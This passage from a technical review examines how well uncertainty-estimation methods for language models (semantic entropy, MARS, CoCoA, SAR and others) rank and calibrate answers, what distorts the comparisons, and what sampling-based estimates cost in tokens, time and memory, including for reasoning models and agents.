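Here $U$ is the uncertainty score, $U_{\min}$ is the lowest score in the test set, and $q$ is the score that 98% of the test set falls below. The answer with the lowest uncertainty gets a confidence of 1, and the most uncertain 2% get 0.

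Rescaling is convenient because it needs no labelled answers, but without them nothing ties the resulting confidence to accuracy. The answer with the lowest uncertainty score gets a confidence of 1, even if half of similar answers are wrong. The confidence also depends on the other questions in the set. An uncertainty score of 1 becomes a confidence of 0.8 if the scores run from 0 to 5, and 0.5 if they run from 0 to 2.

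The alternative is to fit the confidences to answers whose correctness is known. In their 2025 comparison of 19 methods, Bakman and colleagues used isotonic regression, which fits the step function that best matches the labels and never decreases. Suppose five answers, sorted from least to most trusted, are labelled 0, 1, 0, 1 and 1, where 1 means right and 0 means wrong. The second and third labels are out of order, so the method replaces both with their average, and the fitted confidences are 0, 0.5, 0.5, 1 and 1.

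Five labels are too few. Bakman and colleagues used 100, which is still not many, because a step that rests on 20 answers, 80% of them right, has a standard error of about 9 percentage points. They used the fitted values as inputs for combining methods and reported the PRR of the combinations, so the results don't show how accurate the confidences were.

A fit of this kind can merge neighbouring scores but never reverses the order of two answers, so it can't make a score better at separating right answers from wrong ones. If a score carries no information about correctness, the best fit gives every answer the same confidence, equal to the model's overall accuracy. Gains in AUROC therefore matter for calibration, because they allow the fitted confidences to be more informative. But the match between confidence and accuracy comes from the fit, which works just as well on length-normalised scores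 as on MARS or CoCoA scores.

### How well do the values carry over to new questions?

A fitted confidence stays accurate only if a given score corresponds to the same chance of being correct on new questions. Bakman and colleagues' test of cut-offs comes closer to measuring this than AUROC does. They set cut-offs on 500 labelled answers to catch target shares of the errors, then measured how far the actual shares were from the targets, on average, on 1,000 TriviaQA questions. The team includes the developers of MARS and LARS, two of the 19 methods tested.

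When the 500 labelled answers also came from TriviaQA, 17 of the 19 methods missed by less than 5 percentage points with Llama-3-8B. When they came from the mathematics problems of GSM8K, semantic entropy missed by 7.3 points, MARS by 7.7, length-normalised scoring by 10.3, SAR by 10.7, SentSAR by 12.3 and LARS by 13.0. Only MARS, semantic entropy and two versions of eccentricity (a measure of how widely the samples are scattered in meaning) stayed below 10 points for both models and all three sources of labels. One of the team's own methods did well and the other did badly, which is some reassurance that the test was fair.

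### What calibration errors measure

*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* is one of the few studies to report calibration error for CoCoA. It uses a single model, the 3-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 Instruct, and tests CoCoA on at most 500 questions from each of four datasets. CoCoA had ten samples per question at a temperature of 0.7 and multiplied the raw-product uncertainty by dissimilarity according to an NLI model. The table compares it with the raw product alone, which needs no samples:

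| Dataset | Raw product: calibration error | CoCoA: calibration error | Raw product: AUROC | CoCoA: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.203 | 0.160 | 0.673 | 0.687 |
| SQuAD (questions about a passage) | 0.122 | 0.062 | 0.836 | 0.844 |
| TriviaQA | 0.147 | 0.167 | 0.841 | 0.841 |
| GSM8K | 0.104 | 0.081 | 0.838 | 0.786 |

The paper's table only partly supports its conclusion that CoCoA is the most reliable method overall and improves both calibration and ranking. CoCoA has the lowest calibration error on SQuAD and GSM8K but not on the other two datasets. On GSM8K it is better calibrated than the raw product but clearly worse at ranking.

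These calibration errors also depend heavily on the rescaling. On BoolQ, the raw product's average confidence was 58.7%, while the model was right 79.0% of the time. This 20.3-point gap equals the entire calibration error, so no bin's average confidence exceeded its accuracy. Adding a constant to all the confidences would have removed much of the error without changing the method. CoCoA's average confidence was closer to the accuracy, at 65.2%, which seems to explain most of its advantage on BoolQ.

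The rescaled values can still work as a filter. Keeping only answers with a CoCoA confidence above 0.8 raised accuracy on TriviaQA from 60.8% to 87.1%, leaving 264 of 500 answers, and on GSM8K from 68.0% to 89.2%, leaving 194. The same cut-off kept 72% of answers on SQuAD but only 33% on BoolQ. The scale was set separately for each dataset using the test answers, so a new system could not simply reuse the 0.8 cut-off.

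Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, provide a broader set of figures. Working at Nanjing University, they compared 21 existing methods on TriviaQA, GSM8K and HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, and reported measures of ranking and calibration side by side. They used two small Qwen3 models, two small Llama 3.2 models and DeepSeek-V3, a much larger model that they reached through an online service. When the small models answered TriviaQA questions directly, without first writing out their reasoning, the results included:

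| Model | Length-normalised: AUROC | MARS: AUROC | Semantic entropy: AUROC | Length-normalised: calibration error | MARS: calibration error | Semantic entropy: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 0.710 | 0.717 | 0.699 | 0.739 | 0.659 | 0.662 |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.821 | 0.824 | 0.753 | 0.603 | 0.533 | 0.512 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.628 | 0.626 | 0.769 | 0.642 | 0.448 | 0.453 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.606 | 0.584 | 0.814 | 0.379 | 0.253 | 0.306 |

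MARS had a lower calibration error than length-normalised scoring for all four models, but it hardly changed the ranking and made it worse for both Llama models. The original claim, by contrast, was based on a better ranking. Calibration error probably fell because MARS gives more weight to uncertain content words, which tends to lower its scores. These models got about half or more of the questions wrong, so lower scores match their accuracy better, regardless of which answers receive them.

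All the errors in the table are large. An error of 0.533 means the confidence scores were off by 53 percentage points on average, so the scores are too inaccurate to be read as probabilities.

The GSM8K results show most clearly how much calibration error depends on the model's accuracy. When Qwen3-1.7B had to answer immediately, it solved only a few per cent of the problems, and MARS had a calibration error of 0.887. When the model wrote out its reasoning first, about 70% of its answers were right, and the calibration error of MARS fell to 0.041, although the MARS formula had not changed. With reasoning, MARS had an AUROC of 0.665, lower than the raw product's 0.708, even though the raw product had a much higher calibration error of 0.694.

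Other methods also show that better ranking doesn't always come with better calibration. Asking Qwen3-4B whether its own TriviaQA answer was true, and using the probability of "true" as the score, gave the highest AUROC of any method for that model (0.858) but a calibration error of 0.535. Asking the model to state a confidence gave a lower AUROC, 0.731, and a lower calibration error, 0.201. On GSM8K without reasoning, eccentricity ranked Qwen3-4B's answers slightly worse than chance, with an AUROC of 0.473. Its calibration error was still just 0.077, because the model was wrong nearly every time and the confidence scores were uniformly low.

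### Do the ranking gains survive?

The TriviaQA results of Ou and colleagues agree with the re-test of MARS inside semantic entropy and go further. They class MARS among the methods that use several answers, which if anything should have helped it, but on average it did no better than the plain length-normalised score of one answer. The original gain for single answers, about 0.05 on TriviaQA, came from older models and a prompt that encouraged full sentences. If the newer models mostly answered in a word or two, MARS had few words to weight differently.

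Semantic entropy, which groups sampled answers by meaning, beat the length-normalised score by 0.14 and 0.21 with the Llama models but trailed it by 0.01 and 0.07 with the Qwen models.

Deg and EigV, the two methods that Ou and colleagues rank best over all their measures, use no token probabilities. Both measure how similar each sampled answer is to every other. Deg averages the similarities, and EigV uses the eigenvalues of a matrix built from them as a soft count of the distinct meanings. Deg uses no scoring function, yet on TriviaQA it had a higher AUROC than semantic entropy for three of the four small models and equalled it for the fourth. But with Qwen3-4B, Deg reached only 0.757, while the length-normalised score of a single answer reached 0.821 and the raw product of that answer's token probabilities reached 0.847.

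The results for CoCoA are more favourable but uneven. In the Munich tests, its AUROC ranged from 0.052 below that of the raw product to 0.014 above it, and was slightly lower on average. Each AUROC has a standard error of roughly 0.02 on most of these datasets, so the small gains could be noise. The drop on GSM8K is less likely to be noise. It may come from the NLI model, which is poor at detecting whether two worked solutions agree.

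Agnimo and colleagues, who did not develop any of the scoring functions discussed here, got better results for CoCoA in a larger study. They tested 46 estimators on four tasks with Mistral-7B-Instruct, Llama-2-7B-chat and Llama-2-13B-chat, using about 2,000 questions per task. Across the twelve combinations of model and task, CoCoA with the raw product was one of the two methods that best combined a high average AUROC with a stable rank. The other was claim-conditioned probability, which needs no samples and uses an NLI model to check whether the alternatives to each token would have changed the meaning. The raw product alone had a comparable average, but its rank varied more.

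CoCoA's scores had a rank correlation of at least 0.78 with the raw product, so adding samples left much of the ranking unchanged, at least for these models. Some correlation is unavoidable because the raw product is one of CoCoA's two factors.

The more damaging result concerns all the methods. Agnimo and colleagues ranked the estimators for every combination of task and model, and compared the rankings using Kendall's τ, which is 1 if two rankings agree on every pair and 0 if they agree on half. With the model fixed and the task changed, the average was between 0.09 and 0.13. At 0.1, two rankings agree on 55% of pairs, barely more than chance. With the task fixed and the model changed, agreement was better but varied by task, from 0.30 to 0.71. Knowing which method works best on trivia is therefore of little use in choosing one for another task. (They also report a "rank-calibration error".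 It checks whether expected quality falls as uncertainty rises, so despite its name it does not test whether any confidence has the right value.)

Combining methods avoids having to choose one. Bakman and colleagues put all 19 scores on a common scale and took the plain average. With GPT-4o-mini on TriviaQA, this raised PRR from 0.77 for the best single method to 0.83. Averaging the raw scores gave only 0.76, because methods with large numbers dominate the average. On GSM8K, the rescaled average fell short of the best single method, at 0.67 against 0.69 for GPT-4o-mini and 0.62 against 0.72 for Llama-3-8B. An average that comes close may still be the safer option, since nobody knows in advance which single method will be best, but it requires computing all 19 scores.

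### Changed prompts and long answers

Benchmarks usually give the model one clean question at a time. Bakman and colleagues also tested questions with one or two mistyped characters and questions that followed three earlier exchanges, on the same subject or a different one. Most methods did about as well as before, except for a score based on the model's attention patterns, which did worse after earlier exchanges.

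An instruction to sound confident did more harm. For Llama-3-8B, the instruction was to avoid hesitation and answer with conviction, and an automated search found a similar one for GPT-4o-mini. PRR fell on several datasets, most noticeably for probability-based methods with GPT-4o-mini. Methods that compare the samples lost less. Such a prompt plausibly raises the token probabilities without changing which facts the model produces. The two models are hard to compare, though, because only GPT-4o-mini's prompt was selected by a search. The problem can arise without an attacker, since many companies put such instructions in their system prompts for style.

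Long answers need a different procedure because a single answer, such as a biography, may mix true and false claims. Bakman and colleagues first had GPT-4o-mini split the text into single claims. In the most successful of their three strategies, the tested model then wrote a question to which the claim is the answer and generated a new answer to it. The uncertainty method scored the new answer if it agreed with the claim; if it disagreed, the claim got a very high uncertainty score. Writing several questions per claim and averaging the results usually helped.

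Even so, PRR was noticeably lower than on short questions, and it was lower on a mix of 38 topics than on biographies. The tests used only 50 prompts from each dataset. It is also unclear how much of the result is due to the uncertainty methods, since comparing the new answer with the claim is already a small test of agreement.

### What could distort the comparisons

All these figures depend on correctness labels, which contain errors. Suppose half the answers are right and a method has a true AUROC of 0.80. If the labeller mislabels a random 10% of the answers, the measured AUROC drops to 0.74. Random errors pull every method's AUROC towards 0.5 and make real differences look smaller, but they don't favour any method.

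Labelling errors that depend on length can favour scores that penalise length. If the reference answer is "Paris" and the reply is "The capital city of France is Paris", one of the reply's seven words matches. The usual measure of word overlap, which balances the share of matching words in the reply against the share in the reference, is then 0.25, so a threshold of 0.5 marks the correct reply wrong. The raw product of token probabilities penalises length, so it gets credit for detecting an error that isn't there. This probably happened when Duan and colleagues tested SAR.

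Using a language model as the judge avoids this problem but can introduce others. In the tests by Bakman and colleagues, GPT-4o-mini judged all the answers, including its own, although it could see the reference answers. LARS may have had an advantage in its original tests because GPT-3.5-turbo labelled both the training and the test answers, and a network trained on those labels can learn to predict the judge's consistent errors as well as whether an answer is correct.

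Agnimo and colleagues repeated their labelling with a second model to check how much the choice of judge matters. The two judges largely agreed on short answers and on questions about things that don't exist. On long answers, the second judge found fewer errors, but the ranking of answers by quality and the comparison between methods stayed much the same. This suggests that the results don't depend much on which of two capable judges is used, but it doesn't show that the older results based on word overlap are reliable.

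Length can also matter when the labels are sound. Agnimo and colleagues used RAGTruth, a dataset in which human annotators marked every statement that a supplied text didn't support. With Llama-2-13B, 27% of the shortest fifth of answers contained such a statement, compared with 85% of the longest fifth. Token count had an AUROC of 0.75, higher than any of the uncertainty methods. Within groups of answers of similar length, it was barely better than chance, at 0.54 to 0.57. In the same groups, the raw product and claim-conditioned probability still reached 0.64 to 0.75 for Mistral, but the raw product was near or below chance for both Llama models.

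The same study shows how much the field's reliance on short trivia makes the methods look better than they are. On short questions about Wikipedia articles, every family of estimators did better than chance, and the families based on token probabilities and on samples did best. On RAGTruth, most were close to chance. In RAGTruth, a statement counts as an error if the supplied text doesn't support it, even if it is true. A model may well add a fact that it has learned thoroughly and repeats every time, in which case neither its probabilities nor its samples indicate the error.

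Most of these tests are also limited to open models with between 1 and 13 billion parameters, because researchers need the token probabilities and can afford the samples. The results of Ou and colleagues for DeepSeek-V3 suggest that the methods may work less well on larger models. On TriviaQA, Deg had an AUROC of 0.836 with Llama-3.2-3B and only 0.573 with DeepSeek-V3, and most of the other methods they ran on DeepSeek-V3 also had AUROCs barely above chance. Ou and colleagues report that the methods did better on average with DeepSeek-V3 on this dataset, but their average includes measures that, unlike AUROC, rise when the model answers more questions correctly.

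### Errors that the model repeats

The figure may be low because a strong model makes few arbitrary errors and repeats most of its remaining mistakes in every sample. Weighted semantic entropy and CoCoA are both zero when all the samples give the same wrong answer.

Errors that a model repeats in every sample limit how well any measure of agreement can perform. Suppose a model answers 100 questions and gets 80 right, giving the same answer to each of those 80 in every sample. Of the 20 wrong answers, 8 vary between samples and 12 don't. A measure of agreement ranks the right answers above the 8 that vary but ties them with the other 12, and AUROC counts each tie as half. The AUROC is therefore $(8 + 12 \times 0.5)/20 = 0.70$, and drawing more samples would not raise it.

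For DeepSeek-V3 on TriviaQA, counting the groups of answers gave an AUROC of 0.572. If the right answers never varied, as in the example, this would mean only about 14% of the wrong ones varied. Real answers don't fit that assumption exactly, so the 14% is only a rough estimate.

Asking the model to check itself may not help with these errors either. Ou and colleagues tested BSDetector, which combines the agreement between samples with the model's own assessment of its answer. With DeepSeek-V3 on GSM8K, it reached 0.810, compared with 0.690 for counting groups. On TriviaQA, it reached 0.582, almost the same as counting groups. A model can recheck a calculation, but it will probably confirm a false fact that it has learned.

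*Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models* warns that consistency fails as a signal when a model repeats the same error across samples. For risky uses, it suggests replacing the product of CoCoA's two factors with the larger of the two, so that an answer would get a high uncertainty score if either its probability were low or the samples disagreed. The paper does not test this rule, and the two factors would first need to be put on a common scale. The rule would also reject more correct answers, and it would still miss a wrong answer to which the model assigns high probability.

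Labelled answers can help in a limited way. A scoring function trained on labels, such as LARS, may learn which kinds of question attract misconceptions, because the labels come from outside the model. Fitting confidences to labels helps less. In the example, 92 answers have complete agreement and 80 of them are right, so a fit gives each of the 92 a confidence of 87% and the other 8 a confidence of zero. These confidences are perfectly calibrated on those questions. The user can learn from them that about one in eight of the unanimous answers is wrong, but not which ones.

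## What does one estimate cost, and how does the cost grow?

Sampling costs the same whether the samples expose an error or all repeat it. For each question, a system pays to generate the answers, to compare them with one another, and to run any extra model that the scoring function uses:

$$C = K\,C_{\text{gen}} + N_{\text{cmp}}\,C_{\text{cmp}} + N_{\text{score}}\,C_{\text{score}}$$

Here $C_{\text{gen}}$ is the cost of one generation, $C_{\text{cmp}}$ and $C_{\text{score}}$ are the costs of one pass through the comparison model and the scoring model, and $N_{\text{cmp}}$ and $N_{\text{score}}$ are the numbers of those passes. If the evaluated answer comes from a separate run, it adds another generation, but the user needs that one anyway. The final arithmetic adds a negligible amount, less than a thousandth of a second per question in the tests by Duan and colleagues.

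The number of samples, $K$, is typically between 5 and 20, according to *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* (2026). A model can process all the tokens of a prompt at once, but it has to generate an answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it. This sequential generation is usually the largest part of the cost, and it grows in proportion to $K$ times the answer length, according to *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling* (2026).

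### Comparisons and scoring models

Testing entailment in both directions between all pairs of $K$ answers takes $K(K-1)$ passes through the NLI model. Going from five answers to ten raises the number of passes from 20 to 90, a factor of 4.5.

The grouping procedure of semantic entropy often needs fewer passes, because it compares each answer only with the first member of each existing group. If all the answers agree, they form one group, and five answers take 8 passes and ten take 18. The procedure needs the full 20 or 90 passes only when every answer differs from the others, and a program can halve that number by skipping the second direction whenever the first test fails. Comparison therefore takes the most passes on questions where the model is least certain.

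The other methods need these numbers of passes through their auxiliary models, assuming answers of 20 tokens and one similarity pass per pair:

| Step | Five samples | Ten samples |
|---|---|---|
| NLI in both directions, all pairs | 20 | 90 |
| Similarity between all pairs (SentSAR) | 10 | 45 |
| Similarity to the evaluated answer (CoCoA) | 5 | 10 |
| Token relevance (TokenSAR) | 100 | 200 |
| Learned scoring network (MARS or LARS) | 5 | 10 |

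Full SAR needs the passes of both SentSAR and TokenSAR, which makes 110 for five samples and 245 for ten.

Bakman and colleagues put the additional computation and memory for MARS at about 1.5% for a language model with 7 billion parameters and 0.8% for one with 13 billion. These figures match the ratio of the MARS network's 110 million parameters to the language model's, and are not timings. The added delay, as a share of the language model's generation time, could be larger for a one-word answer and smaller for a long one, because the MARS network reads the answer in one pass while the language model writes it token by token.

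TokenSAR takes much more computation. It runs one pass of a similarity model for each answer token, and each pass processes the question and answer twice, once in full and once with that token missing. For a 15-token question and a 20-token answer, the 20 passes process about 1,400 tokens in total. The similarity model, RoBERTa-large, has about 355 million parameters, roughly a twentieth of a 7-billion-parameter model, so the work is comparable to processing 70 tokens with the larger model. That is twice the 35 tokens the larger model processes to read the question and write the answer. With a 100-token answer, scoring takes about ten times as much arithmetic as generating the answer, because both the number of passes and the length of each pass grow with the answer.

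The passes take less time than the amount of arithmetic suggests, because they are independent and can run in parallel. The same is true of the NLI comparisons, which can also require a lot of arithmetic when ten short answers all disagree.

Learned scoring functions also require a fixed amount of computation before they can be used. Yaldiz and colleagues used about 34 GPU-hours to label the answers and train the network for one model and dataset. That is about two minutes of GPU time per question when spread over a thousand questions, and 0.12 seconds when spread over a million, which is less than most language models need to write a sentence.

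### How many tokens does sampling use?

Zhu, Liu and Zhu (2026), in *Towards Generation-Efficient Uncertainty Estimation in Large Language Models*, counted the tokens that different methods generate per question. They used two recent models with 4 billion parameters and three datasets, including emrQA, a set of questions about electronic medical records:

| Model and dataset | One answer | Semantic entropy |
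|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, CoQA | 19.4 | 195.9 |
| Qwen3.5-4B, emrQA | 43.3 | 430.2 |
| Gemma4-4B, NewsQA | 20.8 | 209.7 |
| Gemma4-4B, emrQA | 21.5 | 216.1 |

The ratio is close to ten in every row, as it would be with ten samples per question. The total number of tokens also depends on how long the model's answers are. Qwen wrote about twice as many tokens as Gemma on the medical questions, so sampling from it also took about twice as many.

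These counts leave out the prompt, which can be much longer than the answer. In the CoQA tests in *Attention-Path Fragility as an Uncertainty Signal in Large Language Models* (Kim, Ji and colleagues, 2026), the median prompt had 490 tokens and the median answer from a 4-billion-parameter model had 4. With these lengths, one answer requires processing 494 tokens. Ten answers require 530 if the system processes the prompt once and shares the result between samples, but 4,940 if it processes the prompt again for each one. Sharing therefore saves a lot of computation when the prompt is long and the answers are short, but little in the opposite case.

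The same difference can affect what a commercial service charges. Suppose a service charges \$1 per million prompt tokens and \$5 per million generated tokens (invented prices). A million of these CoQA questions would cost \$510 with one answer each. With ten samples each, they would cost \$690 if the service charged for the prompt once per question, and \$5,100 if it charged for the prompt with every sample.

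### Where does the time go?

Duan and colleagues timed the steps on a single A40 GPU, a model from 2020, using Vicuna-13b and five samples for each of 1,000 science questions:

| Step | Seconds per question |
|---|---|
| Generating five answers | 4.09 |
| Computing their token probabilities | 1.19 |
| Grouping by meaning, for semantic entropy | 1.50 |
| Measuring similarity, for SentSAR | 2.58 |

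Generation took 60% of semantic entropy's 6.78 seconds and 52% of SentSAR's 7.86 seconds. A system could avoid most of the 1.19 seconds spent computing probabilities by saving them during generation, when the model computes them anyway. The table of timings omits TokenSAR and full SAR, which would probably have been slower because they need a pass for every token.

Comparisons take a much smaller share of the time in the newer measurements by Kim and colleagues, who used part of an H100 GPU:

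| Step | CoQA | SQuAD |
|---|---|---|
| One greedy answer | 4.14 s | 0.75 s |
| Ten samples in one batch | 4.41 s | 1.28 s |
| Grouping by meaning | 0.18 s | 0.13 s |

Grouping took 4% as long as sampling on CoQA and 10% as long on SQuAD. In the tests by Duan and colleagues, it took 37% as long, even though there were half as many samples to group. This is probably because the newer program ran the comparisons together instead of one at a time.

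A four-token CoQA answer shouldn't take 4 seconds on this hardware, and SQuAD answers are longer but took less than a fifth of the time. The model may have kept writing after the answer, and the program may have cut off the rest. If so, the CoQA times cover much more text than the four-token answers.

Other papers also find that the final scoring step takes little time, so making it faster would hardly change the total. *LLMs Uncertainty Quantification via Adaptive Conformal Semantic Entropy* (2026) compares three methods that draw ten samples, and generating the samples took most of the time for all three. *Semantic Uncertainty Quantification of Hallucinations in LLMs* (2026) presents a method that borrows its mathematics from quantum physics, and its scoring step adds 6 to 10 milliseconds per question on an A6000 GPU.

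Researchers can test many uncertainty methods on one set of sampled answers. The experiments for *SeSE* (2025), another method based on the meanings of sampled answers, needed between 2 and 24 hours of generation for each combination of model and set-up on two 96-gigabyte GPUs. Every uncertainty score was then computed from the same saved answers, so each additional method added very little computation. A deployed system can't reuse answers this way, because it has to generate new ones for each new question from a user.

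### Computation and waiting time

Ten samples contain about ten times as much generated text as one answer, but the user need not wait ten times as long if the model generates them in a batch. Kim and colleagues found that a batch of ten took 7% longer than a single answer on CoQA and 71% longer on SQuAD.

To write a token, the GPU must read the model's weights from memory, and for a single answer this reading takes longer than the arithmetic. When ten answers run in a batch, the GPU reads the weights once per step and uses them for ten tokens, so each step takes little longer than it would for one answer, until the arithmetic or the memory that the answers occupy becomes the limit.

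Without batching, the waiting time grows in proportion to the number of samples. Duan and colleagues report 4.09 seconds for generating five answers and 1.64 seconds for two, which is two fifths of 4.09 after rounding. Either their program generated the answers one after another, or they calculated the second figure from the first. Either way, the timings don't show how long parallel sampling would take.

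Batching saves less on a busy server. A commercial service normally fills its batches with requests from different users, so ten extra samples take places that other requests could have used. The user may notice little difference, but the server answers fewer questions per hour. If generation is the bottleneck and prompts are short, a service that draws ten samples per question in addition to the evaluated answer needs close to eleven times as much capacity. Measurements on an otherwise idle GPU don't show this increase.

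Even with unlimited parallel capacity, the estimate isn't ready until the longest sample finishes. Suppose each answer has a 10% chance of running to twice the usual length. The chance that at least one of ten will is $1 - 0.9^{10}$, or 65%, so the estimate usually takes twice as long as a typical answer.

How much the delay matters depends on what the system does with the estimate. If it only shows a warning next to the answer, the user can start reading at once and see the warning a few seconds later. If it uses the estimate to decide whether to show the answer, the user has to wait for every sample and can't watch the answer appear word by word. *Semantic Self-Distillation for Language Model Uncertainty* calls the added latency unacceptable in many applications, such as interactive agents.

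Published cost comparisons are hard to combine because they count different things. Zhu and colleagues count generated tokens and leave out prompts. *An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) counts only the time spent after the model has written the evaluated answer, and reports that its single-answer method is 46 to 107 times faster than sampling. Leaving out the time spent writing the answer can greatly increase the reported speedup. For example, if writing the answer takes 1 second, sampling another 10, and a single-answer method another 0.1, the single-answer method is 100 times faster than sampling when the writing time is left out, but only 10 times faster when it is included (1.1 seconds against 11).

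### Longer answers and reasoning

The compute needed to generate answers grows at least in proportion to their length. *Uncertainty Localization in LLM Reasoning via Embedding Perturbations* (2026) reports an average of 12.79 seconds per response from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on a GH200, a recent Nvidia processor. At that rate, generating ten responses one after another would take more than two minutes. Generating them in a batch would shorten the wait considerably, but the GPU would still have to do the work for all ten.

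Long answers also fill the GPU's memory. To avoid recomputing earlier tokens at every step, a model stores intermediate results for each of them in a key-value cache. In Llama-3.1-8B, the cache takes up about 131 kilobytes per token at the usual precision. A response of 10,000 tokens needs 1.3 gigabytes and ten of them need 13, nearly as much as the 16 gigabytes of the model itself. The samples can share the cache for the prompt, but each needs its own cache for its answer. Long answers therefore limit how many samples fit in a batch, so the waiting time begins to rise with $K$.

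Reasoning models greatly widen the gap between the compute needed to generate samples and the compute needed to compare them. If a model writes 2,000 tokens of reasoning before a five-token answer, ten samples take 20,050 tokens, but the NLI model needs only the last five tokens of each to group the answers. At a hypothetical price of \$5 per million generated tokens, answering a million questions once each would cost about \$10,000, and drawing ten samples for each question would add about \$100,000.

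Measuring uncertainty requires generating new reasoning for each sample, because most of the uncertainty lies in which line of reasoning the model takes. Generating the reasoning once and sampling only the final answer would take much less compute, but the samples would nearly always agree, because the answer is usually settled by the end of the reasoning.

Long answers are also a problem for the auxiliary models. RoBERTa-large has the same 512-token limit as the network in LARS, so two answers of about 250 tokens already fill its input, and the program has to cut or split longer ones. The number of tokens TokenSAR processes also grows with the square of the answer length. For the earlier 15-token question and just one of the $K$ samples, a 250-token answer, its 250 passes process more than 130,000 tokens.

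### Checking one claim at a time

A long answer with several claims needs a separate estimate for each one if the user is to know which of them to doubt. In the claim-by-claim procedure from the 2025 comparison of 19 methods, the tested model answers new questions about every claim. If there are $c$ claims, $q$ questions per claim and $K$ samples per question, the number of answers to generate is:

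$$N_{\text{answers}} = c\,q\,(K + 1)$$

A biography with 20 claims, two questions per claim and five samples per question needs 20 × 2 × (5 + 1) = 240 answers. The added 1 is the new answer whose uncertainty the method estimates. Writing the questions takes another 40 generations, and splitting the text into claims takes at least one more.

The 240 answers are short, at 20 tokens each, so they total 4,800 tokens, twelve times the length of a 400-token biography. Sampling five complete biographies would take only 2,000 tokens, but comparing them as wholes wouldn't show which claims are unreliable. The model can generate the answers in parallel once the questions are written. However, it has to split the biography into claims, write the questions and answer them in that order, so the user waits for at least three rounds of generation after the biography is complete.

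A method that needs only one answer per question would remove the sampling factor but not the factors for claims and questions, so this example would still need 40 answers.

### Agents

An agent is a language model that works towards a goal in several steps, for instance by searching a database, reading the results and deciding what to look up next. For an agent, one sample may be a whole trajectory, the full sequence of steps and results up to the final answer. *LProp* (Shi, Zhang et al., 2026) tested this kind of sampling with agents that could take up to six steps to answer questions requiring several facts. Three of the methods it compared, including semantic entropy, sampled ten trajectories per question in addition to the one being evaluated. If the six-step limit also applies to these samples, they can add up to 60 steps per question.

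The context also grows at every step. Suppose an agent starts with a prompt of 1,000 tokens, writes 100 tokens at each of six steps, and gets 500 tokens back from a tool after each step except the last. If the model rereads its full context at every step, it reads 15,000 tokens over the trajectory and writes 600. For ten trajectories, it reads 150,000 tokens and writes 6,000. With a cache that keeps everything already processed, it reads only 26,000 tokens, made up of 1,000 for the shared initial prompt and 2,500 of tool results for each trajectory. The tool results are counted separately because each trajectory has its own history once the agent has taken different actions.

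The extra trajectories improved error detection only modestly. With Qwen3-8B on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require combining facts from several articles, semantic entropy had an AUROC of 0.753, compared with 0.713 for the average token entropy of the evaluated trajectory alone.

In a separate experiment, Shi and colleagues counted all the tokens that an agent's model reads and writes when uncertainty passes from one step to the next. Depending on the model and dataset, UProp, which samples trajectories and alternative decisions, used between 4,489 and 23,549 tokens per question, while SAUP, which combines the uncertainties of individual steps, used between 1,633 and 12,711. UProp used 1.8 to 2.9 times as many tokens as SAUP in each setting. These ratios are much smaller than ten, but both methods' counts include a final step in which the agent reconsiders its answer, so they don't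 isolate the tokens used for sampling. Shi and colleagues also caution that using fewer tokens doesn't reduce time or memory proportionally.

Sampling an agent repeatedly can take money and time that token counts don't include, because each trajectory may call a paid search service or run a slow program. Some actions also can't be repeated just to measure uncertainty. For example, an agent can't book ten flights to see whether the bookings agree, so the samples would have to stop before the booking or run in a simulation.

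### Access to token probabilities

Paying for the samples isn't always enough, because most scoring functions also need token probabilities, which the program can only use if the model's provider supplies them. The methods differ in what they require:

| Information required | Methods |
|---|---|
| Text of the samples only | Discrete semantic entropy, number of groups, Deg, EigV |
| Text of the samples, and token probabilities of the evaluated answer | CoCoA with the raw product or perplexity |
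| Token probabilities of every sample | Predictive entropy and weighted semantic entropy, with any scoring function; SentSAR and SAR |
| Probabilities of the whole vocabulary at each step | CoCoA with mean token entropy |
| The model's internal activations | Classifiers trained on activations |

LARS and MARS can also score the evaluated answer alone, and then they need only that answer's token probabilities.

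In 2023, Duan and colleagues wrote that commercial providers widely support access to token probabilities, but they also listed the need for this access as a limitation. Support can differ between providers and between models from the same provider. A company that builds a system around a score that needs these probabilities depends on a feature that the provider might not offer for its next model. Running an open model avoids this dependence, but the company must then supply the hardware for all the samples.

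Services that reveal probabilities often do so for only the few most likely tokens at each step, so a program can't compute the exact entropy over the vocabulary. The error may be small if the list is long enough. In tests with answers based on a supplied text, Kim and colleagues found that the 64 most likely tokens covered over 95% of the probability even where the model was least certain. A list of five or ten would cover less at those uncertain positions, which matter most for the estimate.

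When a provider hides a reasoning model's reasoning and returns only the final answer, the probabilities of the answer's tokens depend on text the user can't see. They may all be close to 1 because the reasoning has already settled the answer, even if another run would have reached a different one. A score computed only from those probabilities would indicate high confidence whether or not the runs agree. Comparing the final answers from several runs would reveal disagreement without token probabilities, but the user would have to pay for the hidden reasoning in every run.

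## How many samples are enough, and can they be chosen better?

Drawing more samples takes more compute, so the most direct way to reduce compute is to lower the number of samples, $K$. But a small set may miss some of the answers the model could give. Suppose a model gives the right meaning with probability 0.9 and a wrong one with probability 0.1. The wrong meaning will not appear in five samples 59% of the time ($0.9^5$), or in ten samples 35% of the time. A 95% chance of seeing it at least once requires 29 samples.

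### What a small set of samples misses

The true semantic entropy in this example is 0.33. The discrete version estimates it from each meaning's share of the samples. With five samples, the estimate is 0 if the wrong meaning never appears, 0.50 if it appears once and 0.67 if it appears twice. The average over all possible outcomes is 0.22 with five samples and 0.27 with ten. A small set of samples therefore gives a noisy estimate that is too low on average.

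*Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification* (McCabe, Melamed and colleagues, 2025) found the same shortfall in five models with 4 to 12 billion parameters, using the entropy from 100 samples as a proxy for the true entropy. Weighting the groups by token probabilities did not remove the shortfall.

The shortfall is roughly $(M-1)/2K$ for $M$ possible meanings when $K$ is large compared with $M$, so it is greatest for the questions with the most possible meanings. Small samples therefore narrow the gap between uncertain questions and safe ones. This can change the AUROC, whereas an equal shortfall for every question would not.

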